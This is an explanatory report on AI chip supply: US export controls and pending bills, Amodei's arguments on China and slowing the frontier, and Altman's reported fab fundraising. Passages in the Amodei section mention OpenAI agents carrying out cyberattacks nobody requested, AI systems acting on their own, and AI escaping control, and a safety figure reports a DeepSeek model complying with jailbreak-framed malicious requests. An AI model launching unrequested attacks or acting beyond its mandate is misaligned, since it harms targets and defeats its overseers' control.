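# AI chip supply: Amodei on export controls, Altman on new factories, Huang on selling to China

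## How AI chips are made, sold and restricted

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU) designed by the American company Nvidia. Compute is the total computing power available for this work, and a lab's compute limits how large a model it can train and how many people it can serve. People debating the supply of AI chips tend to conflate how many chips the world should make with who may buy them.

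A new fab, which is a factory that makes chips, increases the number of chips. Export controls, the US rules that forbid selling certain goods to certain buyers abroad or require a licence for it, change who gets them. Someone can consistently want more fabs and strict controls, only one of them, or neither. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, wants the United States to keep AI chips and the machines that make them from China. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip seller Nvidia, disagrees with him about who should be able to buy chips and opposes the restrictions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, planned to increase the number of chips, and was seeking trillions of dollars for new fabs, according to press reports in 2024.

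When chips are scarce and every fab is running at full capacity, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American buyers. Export controls therefore also affect how much compute American labs have. Building more fabs would reduce this effect.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia has no chip factories. Its engineers design each chip as a stack of extremely fine patterns and send the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia's main foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the world's most advanced AI chips. Samsung and Intel are the only other companies outside China whose manufacturing technology comes close to TSMC's. In China, the foundry SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

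Inside the fab, lithography machines project the patterns onto a silicon disc one layer at a time, while other machines lay down material, etch it away and check for faults. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship them to China. Chinese fabs have bought many older deep ultraviolet machines, which use light at 193 nanometres. A fab can still make fairly small features with these by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and produces more faulty chips. ASML leads the market for these machines too, well ahead of Nikon of Japan. Much of the other chipmaking equipment comes from the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and from Tokyo Electron in Japan.

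A processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The US has restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024. The processor and its memory are then packaged side by side on a thin base of silicon, which shortens the distance data must travel. TSMC also does most of this packaging. Server makers build the packages into racks and deliver them to data centres. Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 GPUs in one rack. It is already shipping at five cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing.

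At nearly every step up to the data centre, the leading firms are based in the United States or in a few friendly places (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan). Under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if they were produced using American technology or software, even if the goods never enter the United States. Almost every advanced fab uses some American technology or software. Data centres are much harder to control, because they can be built in any country with enough electricity, and a customer in Beijing can rent their chips over the internet without importing anything.

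### The US rules since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules. Since 2023 it has graded chips mainly by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to fit the export rules, scores about 2,370, just under a threshold of 2,400. The B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200, scores about 36,000. A second measure, performance density, divides the score by the chip's area, so that companies cannot avoid the limits by selling more, smaller chips.

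The main steps were these:

- October 2022: BIS began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the steady expansion of controls from this month.
- October 2023: BIS tightened the chip limits, which caught the reduced models that Nvidia had been selling to China. It also covered more kinds of chipmaking equipment and extended those licences to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.
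- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026.
- April to August 2025: The US government told Nvidia in April that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. In July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August the administration agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue.
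- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS put the licensing change into a rule in January 2026.
- 19 November 2026: A new rule began to require licences for AI chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant compute to companies with headquarters in China.

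The H200 rule only partly relaxed the restrictions on sales to China. Until 15 January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse applications to sell the H200 and comparable chips there. It then began judging them case by case, according to the infrastructure company Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips first, and the exporter has to give BIS a list of certain remote users, including any in China, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. BIS still presumes that it will refuse many other sales.

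The November 2026 rule covers the renting of chips. Selling chips to a Chinese company's branch in a country such as Malaysia already needed a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces that requirement to November 2023, and guidance that BIS (2026) issued on 31 May confirmed that it still applied after the diffusion rule ended. But a data centre with a different owner could lawfully buy the chips and rent them to the same Chinese company. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close that gap, as Introl notes, but the executive branch acted first. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

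The rule's threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that operate as a unit. That is roughly 760 H200s or about 330 B200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips in a large training cluster. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than this much computing power to Chinese-headquartered firms, and the requirement still applies if the data centre later changes its customers. Operators that were already supplying such firms above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China. Qualifying American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

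The rule also tightens controls on foundries and packaging firms. When a designer without US approval orders an advanced chip, these firms must presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster think BIS's claims in the rule about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese firms are open to challenge. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

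### The bills before Congress

The H20 and H200 decisions showed that BIS can loosen its rules as easily as it tightens them. Three bills would write limits into law.

The Republican Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on 30 April, with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren among his co-sponsors. It would require BIS to refuse every licence to export the strongest chips to China and a few other countries. The threshold is 21,000 points, above the H200 and well below Blackwell, but it drops to 4,800 or less for chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, so Nvidia could not design a new H200-class chip for the Chinese market. Weaker chips would need individual licences, and Congress would see each one at least 30 days before approval. The bill would also cancel existing licences and block new ones until the administration had sent Congress a national AI strategy.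 In that strategy, the administration would have to judge whether access to American chips would lead China to make fewer of its own, and much of Huang's case depends on this point.

Congress would also require BIS to certify that a sale to China left enough chips and high-bandwidth memory for American buyers, so export approval would depend partly on supply.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. Within 60 days of its passage, the Commerce and State Departments would list the most important equipment and the Chinese facilities that should not have it. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible 90-day extension. If they did not, Washington would apply its own controls to their companies' exports. Existing fabs in China that foreign companies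 own and run could still buy equipment despite the bill's countrywide ban. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* identifies deep ultraviolet lithography as a target, so ASML has the most at stake. A House version has 28 co-sponsors from both parties, and AIP's legislative tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), records that the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April.

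The third, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad, so officials could notice when chips went missing.

All three bills depend on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks announced that the Senate's version included his AI OVERWATCH Act, with an 18-month ban on the strongest chips (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The next day he posted a news item reporting that MATCH and the Chip Security Act were going into the same package of amendments (Banks, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense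 Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg, reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed. Negotiators had already softened MATCH. An earlier draft banned ASML and others from servicing restricted machines in China, whereas the revised version would require them to get American permission. The final text had not appeared as of 4 December. Chip provisions have been dropped from a defence bill at this stage before. In 2025 the Senate passed Banks's GAIN AI Act, which gave American buyers priority over Chinese ones for chips, but Nvidia successfully lobbied to have it removed.

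### What each company buys, sells and owns

Anthropic and OpenAI don't make chips, and they rent most of their compute from cloud companies. Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's AI chips as well as Nvidia's. OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia, but in 2025 it signed agreements with AMD, a rival chip designer, and with Broadcom for a chip of its own. Both labs gain when compute is plentiful and cheap, and when Chinese competitors have less of it. So the policies Amodei and Altman have each argued for would help their own companies and, to a large extent, each other's.

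Nvidia gains from selling to as many customers as possible. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Faisal puts Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips in China at $2.4 billion for the quarter, about 2% of revenue, and reports that the company has stopped selling the H200 under licence. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming none from data-centre chips in China. Huang therefore stands to regain a market that his company has mostly lost if the rules are loosened. Nvidia also has a large stake in how many chips the world makes, since its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the same quarter, according to secwatch.observer.

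Nvidia also invests in its customers. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. Two months later it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of compute from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips. Both investment figures were upper limits, so they don't measure what Nvidia holds today. All its investments in other companies totaled $109.7 billion on 25 October 2026, according to webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026). More than half of that may be recent, since Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, reports that Nvidia spent almost twelve times as much on such stakes as a year before. An analyst quoted there calls Nvidia "double exposed" because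 a slump in AI would hurt both its sales and its shareholdings. Huang's company therefore also has a financial interest in the success of Amodei's.

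## Amodei's case for keeping chips and chipmaking tools from China

Two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, published an op-ed in the Wall Street Journal titled *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). They asked the new administration to combine "strong export controls" with an active effort to develop AI at home. They expected that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and able to do work that takes people months or years, such as designing weapons. They compared this to a country of geniuses inside a data centre, an image Amodei has used ever since.

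Later that month the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and had apparently cost far less to train. Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a Brookings Institution commentary, argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with limited compute. Amodei took the opposite view in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

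### Why cheaper training doesn't reduce the need for chips

Amodei's argument starts from scaling laws, the regular relationship between the compute used to train a model and how well the model performs. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Companies pay ten times as much for the next model because doing so may raise its ability from an undergraduate's level to a PhD's.

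Labs also keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. If a new method doubles efficiency, a result that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms were cutting costs by a factor of about 1.68 a year, and in 2025 he guessed the factor was about 4. He argues that smarter models are worth so much that labs spend everything they save on training better ones, so cheaper training doesn't lower the demand for chips. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, which suggests that efficiency hasn't shrunk the market.

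The Brookings objection is instead that a lab that can't get chips has a stronger reason to look for efficient methods and may find them sooner. Amodei answered that DeepSeek's savings were not unusual, and supported this with a calculation.

### The DeepSeek calculation

DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $6 million for V3, the model on which it built R1. Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. If costs fall 4x a year, they fall 2.8x in nine months, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have been three to four times cheaper to train.

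V3 was also weaker than Sonnet. Amodei put the difference at about 2x on the scaling curve, meaning that a model of V3's quality would have cost half as much as Sonnet even when Sonnet was new. Multiplying the two factors gives a cost six to eight times lower. Amodei used the top of that range and concluded that a training cost about 8x below that of the American models would have been "totally normal". V3 was five times cheaper than Sonnet if Sonnet cost $30 million and eight times cheaper if it cost $48 million, which puts DeepSeek on the trend or a little behind it.

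The result depends on two numbers that Amodei offered as guesses, and he didn't disclose Sonnet's exact cost. At the older rate of 1.68x a year, the expected saving would be only about threefold, and V3 would look like a real jump. Amodei had reason to think that rate was too low, because it left out better hardware and more efficient engineering. But the calculation can't rule out that chip scarcity made DeepSeek's engineers work faster.

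Amodei also answered that DeepSeek hadn't been very short of chips. According to press reports, it had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth roughly $1 billion, and he guessed that the major American labs had only two or three times as many. This weakens the Brookings explanation. It also means that the controls had barely begun to have an effect, so DeepSeek's success was poor evidence for or against them. Amodei expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres.

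He also thought R1's success would be hard to repeat. R1 added a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which improves a model's step-by-step reasoning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Because the method was so new, spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and several companies could afford to compete. Amodei expected this period to end quickly as the cost rose towards billions.

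Things have not turned out as Amodei expected. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper on competition with China, put the American lead at "at least several months" and conceded that Chinese labs were not far behind. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It thinks the controls work but have gaps that Washington can close. A skeptic could conclude from the same record that a capable rival will keep finding new ways around the controls.

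### Millions of chips and two possible worlds

Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have that many chips. China's own chips couldn't compete, so it would need American ones, and he argued that only well-enforced export controls could keep it from getting them.

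If China got the chips, the result would be what Amodei calls a bipolar world, in which the United States and China both have AI that produces extremely rapid advances in science and technology. He doubts that this balance would last. China could put more of its talent and money into military uses, and with its large industrial base it might take a commanding lead. If China didn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have this AI, at least for a time. In this unipolar world, they might make their lead last, because AI can help build better AI. Amodei says it is unclear whether they would succeed.

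Amodei argued that smuggling, the obvious weak point in export controls, is difficult on a large scale. A country can hide $1 billion of trade, he said, but hiding $10 billion is hard and hiding $100 billion is harder still. A million chips might also be physically hard to move. He cited DeepSeek's reported mix of chips as evidence. Any H100s must have entered China illegally, but the H800s had probably arrived before the US banned them in October 2023, and the H20s were still legal. If smuggling were easy, he argued, DeepSeek would have had only H100s.

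This argument is reasonable for chips smuggled across a border, but it doesn't apply to chips rented abroad, which nobody had to hide. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its May 2026 paper and asked the US government to address it. The November 2026 rule tries to do that.

If efficiency improves 4x a year for everyone, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 20 months to reach the leader's current level. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly puts a tenfold advantage at one to two years. Anthropic's figures are consistent with these estimates. It hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. But the lead lasts only as long as the tenfold ratio does, and distillation shortens it, because a lab that copies a stronger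 model's outputs doesn't have to repeat all the work behind them.

The period in which the lead is supposed to matter has also moved later. It was 2026–2027 in January 2025 and 2028 in Anthropic's paper. In September 2026 Amodei wrote of "the next 3-5 years", which runs to 2031. The delay weakens his case, because it gives China more time to build its own chip industry.

### From Davos to a coalition of democracies

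Amodei wants to deny China chipmaking equipment as well as chips, because without the equipment China can't easily replace the chips it is no longer allowed to buy. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's May paper also credits China with excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but Washington has little control over those.

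In January 2026, as the US moved to allow sales of the H200, Amodei told an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Supporters argued that the sales would tie China to American supply chains. Analytics India Magazine reported Amodei's reply that this might make sense for telecoms equipment but that AI is far more powerful. His comparison leaves out that AI, unlike a nuclear warhead, has peaceful uses. He recognises these in the DeepSeek essay, which says that everyone, including people in China, should benefit from AI in science and medicine, and that the aim is only to prevent military dominance. Export controls on chips can't block military uses without also blocking peaceful ones, because the same chip can be used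 for both.

In its May paper, Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, Chinese models are only months behind and cheap enough to spread around the world, and Beijing can sell older chips abroad because smuggled, licensed and rented American chips meet demand at home. To reach the first, Anthropic asks for more enforcement funding and for action against smuggling, overseas data centres and the gaps in equipment controls. It also wants Congress to make clear that distilling American models in this way is illegal.

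By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was proposing a coalition of democracies that would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Countries that met the coalition's standards could join later, and ideally the whole world eventually would. He called the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills "a good first step". He warned that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

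Amodei wants to restrict who gets chips, but none of these proposals would limit how many the world makes. He is content for American and allied companies to make as many as they can. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the US government for more energy construction along with tighter controls, Semafor reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic said extra American and allied chipmaking capacity would help bring about the good outcome. In his June essay, Amodei asks AI companies to cover any rise in electricity prices that their data centres cause, but he doesn't ask them to build fewer.

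### Spending the lead on safety

In September 2026, Amodei gave the lead over China a second purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities without halting it, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

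Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Until the third step succeeds, any slowdown by American companies must be "limited by the lead" over China, a condition Shultz (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If they slowed down more than that, Amodei warns, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps gain the power to dominate democracies militarily.

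America's lead over China limits how long it can slow down AI development. If America is several months ahead, it can slow down by several months without falling behind, which is less than the year or two Amodei wants. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough. In his essay, Amodei therefore asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

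Anthropic had already made the related argument in May that when two rivals are nearly even, companies feel pressure to skip safety tests and governments hesitate to regulate. This is plausible, though American labs were racing each other long before Chinese labs came close to matching them. Amodei himself says that commercial competition makes the risks worse.

The United States may be able to slow AI development for longer than Amodei allows without losing its lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American labs would slow China as well, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Anthropic's own account of distillation supports this argument. If Chinese labs stay close by learning from American models, each month of an American pause would shorten the American lead by less than a month.

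Amodei's current position is also in tension with his DeepSeek essay, where he hoped a temporary lead could become a lasting one as AI helped to build better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits on that process to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems develop their successors largely by themselves. With those limits, the lead would give researchers more time to work on safety but would be less likely to become permanent.

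Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Anthropic's May paper contains some evidence on safety practices. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. But these figures mostly concern misuse by customers. The incidents that alarmed Amodei in September involved AI systems acting on their own at American companies, including Anthropic.

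### China's reply and the security dilemma

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded two days after the September essay appeared, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Stan also presents a Commerce Ministry remark about American "technological hegemony" as a response, but it may not have been one, because the state-run newspaper that carried it dates the ministry's comments on distillation to several days before Amodei published.

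Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who calls the plan contradictory. He points out that Amodei says slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation, yet asks Washington to hold China back to widen America's lead.

Anthropic answers that talks on safety go best when the United States has a large advantage, because Beijing then has more reason to listen. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein agree that Washington needs leverage, but argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the US to make "the threat of throttling" and drop it in exchange for a deal under which both countries slow down. That works only if China gains something by agreeing, but Amodei writes in his November essay of pursuing coordination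 "while also holding the line on export controls". His June proposal does make an offer of a kind, since countries that meet the coalition's standards would get the chips. But those standards include giving up AI-powered repression, and the Communist Party is unlikely to accept them.

A more serious worry is that the strategy could make China more dangerous. In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, a rival sees them as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. Bauschard (2026) applies this idea to Amodei's plan in *The Race to What?*. Faced with an overwhelming American lead, Beijing might think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that China could move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI projects before that lead became lasting. A war over Taiwan would also cut America off from TSMC's fabs.

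Nobody outside Beijing's leadership can say how likely this is. Anthropic notes that China launched its major chip programmes years before the export controls, so the controls can't have started the competition, though they may have intensified it. Amodei compares swordsmen with Marines to show why democracies must be ahead, but the comparison also fairly describes what Chinese planners would fear if America were ahead. He would reply that parity is dangerous too, because he thinks China could win from an equal position. The disagreement is over whether an American lead or parity is riskier, and the DeepSeek essay settles it mostly by assuming that a democratic lead threatens only those who threaten democracies.

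Bauschard also objects that Amodei warns AI may escape human control, yet treats the same systems as tools under the state's control when he writes about China. Amodei's essay does address both cases, saying that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI and would be militarily dangerous even if they kept it. But losing control would endanger China too, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

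The US and China have cooperated a little so far. After the essay appeared, Amodei told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", and Shultz reports that the only agreement Amodei thought likely was a ban on using AI for bioterrorism. Later in September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his November essay. Chip controls were in force at the time, so they don't rule out modest agreements, although a hotline requires far less of either side than slowing down. Leicht and Singer suggest in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that China's position may soften if its companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

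### Anthropic's commercial interest

Chinese models are often cheaper than Anthropic's, and many are free to download. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told Global Times that Amodei wants restrictions to protect his company's competitive advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said that a company that describes AI as decisive for national security becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises. American critics make similar points. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

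Amodei's best reply to the charge of self-interest is that his company has given up business in China. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies majority-owned from China and other restricted countries, wherever those companies operate, and Amodei says no other frontier lab has done the same. He has also attacked chip sales by Nvidia, which supplies Anthropic and agreed to invest in it. Both go against Anthropic's immediate business interests, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation. But the lost sales are probably small next to what Anthropic would gain if its Chinese competitors ran short of compute, and the company benefits from the controls whether or not Amodei is right about the danger.

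## Altman's case for building more chip factories

Early in 2024, newspapers reported that Altman was trying to raise money to have far more AI chips made. His own statements from the time are vaguer, and he has denied the reports' best-known figure.

### What the press reported and what Altman said

Citing unnamed sources, Ludlow, Bass and colleagues (2024) reported in January, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips*, that Altman wanted to set up a worldwide network of chip factories with the leading chipmakers. He had spoken to the Japanese investor SoftBank and to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The talks with G42 alone were about raising $8 billion to $10 billion.

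In February the Wall Street Journal reported a far larger sum. Several people told the paper that the project would cost trillions, but only one gave the range of $5 trillion to $7 trillion, according to the passage that OODA Loop (2024) reproduces. The money would pay for potentially dozens of fabs, according to the summary of the article in Maginative's *Sam Altman Is Raising Trillions to Boost the World’s Chip-Building Capacity*.

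Altman wrote on X that the world needed more fab capacity, energy and data centres than anyone was planning to build, and that OpenAI would try to help. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure* quotes a company spokeswoman who confirmed talks about chips, energy and data centres but gave no figure. When critics attacked the $7 trillion figure, Altman didn't dispute it at first. He told them they could either "grind to help secure our collective future" or write about why it would fail (Daniel, 2024, *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*). Later that month, at an Intel event, he denied having given the number and blamed an anonymous source (Fierce Sensors, *OpenAI CEO Altman again invokes need for oversight of AI*). In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had never said "We're raising $7 trillion".

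That September the New York Times published a fuller account, based on nine people close to the talks. Two people briefed on a meeting at TSMC's headquarters said Altman had told executives there that his vision would take $7 trillion, many years and 36 new fabs, plus more data centres. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company had never considered a multitrillion-dollar project and was exploring one in the hundreds of billions. She added that AI infrastructure worldwide might cost trillions over several decades. Both accounts could be true if Altman was describing what the whole industry would need and his listeners thought he meant to raise $7 trillion. This is a guess, and both accounts rest only on what people have said.

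### How the scheme would have worked

Altman proposed that established foundries such as TSMC, not OpenAI, build and run the new fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion*, which draws on the Journal. Investors would put up the money, perhaps partly as loans. OpenAI would commit to buying a large share of the chips, and the foundries could sell the rest to anyone else. Power companies would run new plants to supply the electricity. Nvidia would have gained too, because TSMC could have made more of its chips.

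A fab costs nearly as much to own half empty as full, so a foundry builds one only if it expects years of orders. Under the arrangement, outside investors would have taken on much of TSMC's risk of unused capacity, and OpenAI's commitment would have given them some assurance that the chips would sell. But OpenAI was taking in a little over $3 billion a year and spending about $7 billion, according to the Times, so it could honour a commitment on this scale only if AI revenue grew enormously.

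Officials in Washington feared that a large role for investors from the United Arab Emirates would give China indirect access to important technology. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, had already asked the Commerce Department to consider sanctions on G42 over its dealings with Huawei and other Chinese companies. In a White House meeting that September, Altman replied that China would work with the Emirates if the United States didn't.

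### Why Altman wants more compute

Altman gives his fullest explanation in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He thinks compute is more like energy than like smartphone chips, because the amount people use depends on the price. If compute is expensive, people will save it for problems like curing cancer, but if it is cheap, Altman will also have an AI read his email all day and suggest what to work on. Demand for phone chips is more fixed. If six billion people own a phone and replace it every two years, the world buys three billion phone chips a year, and a company that made 30 billion couldn't sell ten times as many phones.

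In Altman's view, a shortage of chips limits how capable AI becomes and how many people can afford it. He expected the shortage to get worse. People familiar with his thinking told Ludlow and colleagues that he wanted the industry to act immediately so there would be enough chips near the end of the decade.

Demand since then has largely supported his case. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for a single quarter would come to $520 billion over a year at the same rate, close to the $527 billion that the entire chip industry sold in 2023. The comparison somewhat overstates Nvidia's chip sales, since the company also sells whole systems. High demand also doesn't show that building more factories is the best use of the money. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, asked in 2024 whether spending $7 trillion would serve humanity or mainly OpenAI.

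### What $7 trillion would buy

Seven trillion dollars is about 13 times the chip industry's 2023 sales. It would also cover about 72 years of spending on fab equipment at the $97 billion a year that Tom's Hardware expected for 2024.

A leading-edge fab cost $20 billion to $30 billion at the time, so the money would have paid for 230 to 350 of them. Prices were similar in March 2025, when TSMC put the cost of six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona at $165 billion, or at most $27.5 billion per fab.

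These sums make the plan look stranger than it probably was. The Times says a fab costs up to $43 billion, and 36 fabs at that price would cost about $1.5 trillion, or 22% of the total. If the $7 trillion figure was real, most of it must have been for data centres, the chips to fill them, and power plants. The fabs alone would still have cost about three times the whole chip industry's annual sales.

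### Why money alone doesn't produce chips quickly

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. It blamed part of the wait on a shortage of skilled workers, even though it was at first building only one fab, with government support and designs it already knew. Dozens of fabs built at once would have competed for the same engineers and technicians.

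The 36 fabs would also have competed for machines. ASML sold 44 extreme ultraviolet lithography machines in 2024. If each fab needed 20, a modest number for a large plant, ASML would take about 16 years to fill the order at that rate, even if it sold to no one else. ASML can expand, but only after its lens and laser suppliers do.

Paying only for processor fabs would also just move the shortage to high-bandwidth memory and packaging. Electricity is another limit, and for a long time Altman thought it was the most serious. He told Fridman that energy was "the hardest part", and in October 2025, on the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he discussed why energy was the binding constraint on building chips.

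One person told the Times that TSMC's executives thought the plan so absurd that they took to calling Altman a "podcasting bro", which Tom's Hardware reported in *TSMC execs allegedly dismissed Sam Altman as ‘podcasting bro’*. They reportedly objected that even a few extra fabs were very risky financially. On the record, a spokesman said only that TSMC was open to discussing expansion but had no new investments to announce. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, had been milder in February 2024. He said that people in the AI industry were asking for as many as ten new fabs, and he expected real demand to fall between tens of thousands of wafers and tens of fabs, TechPowerUp reported.

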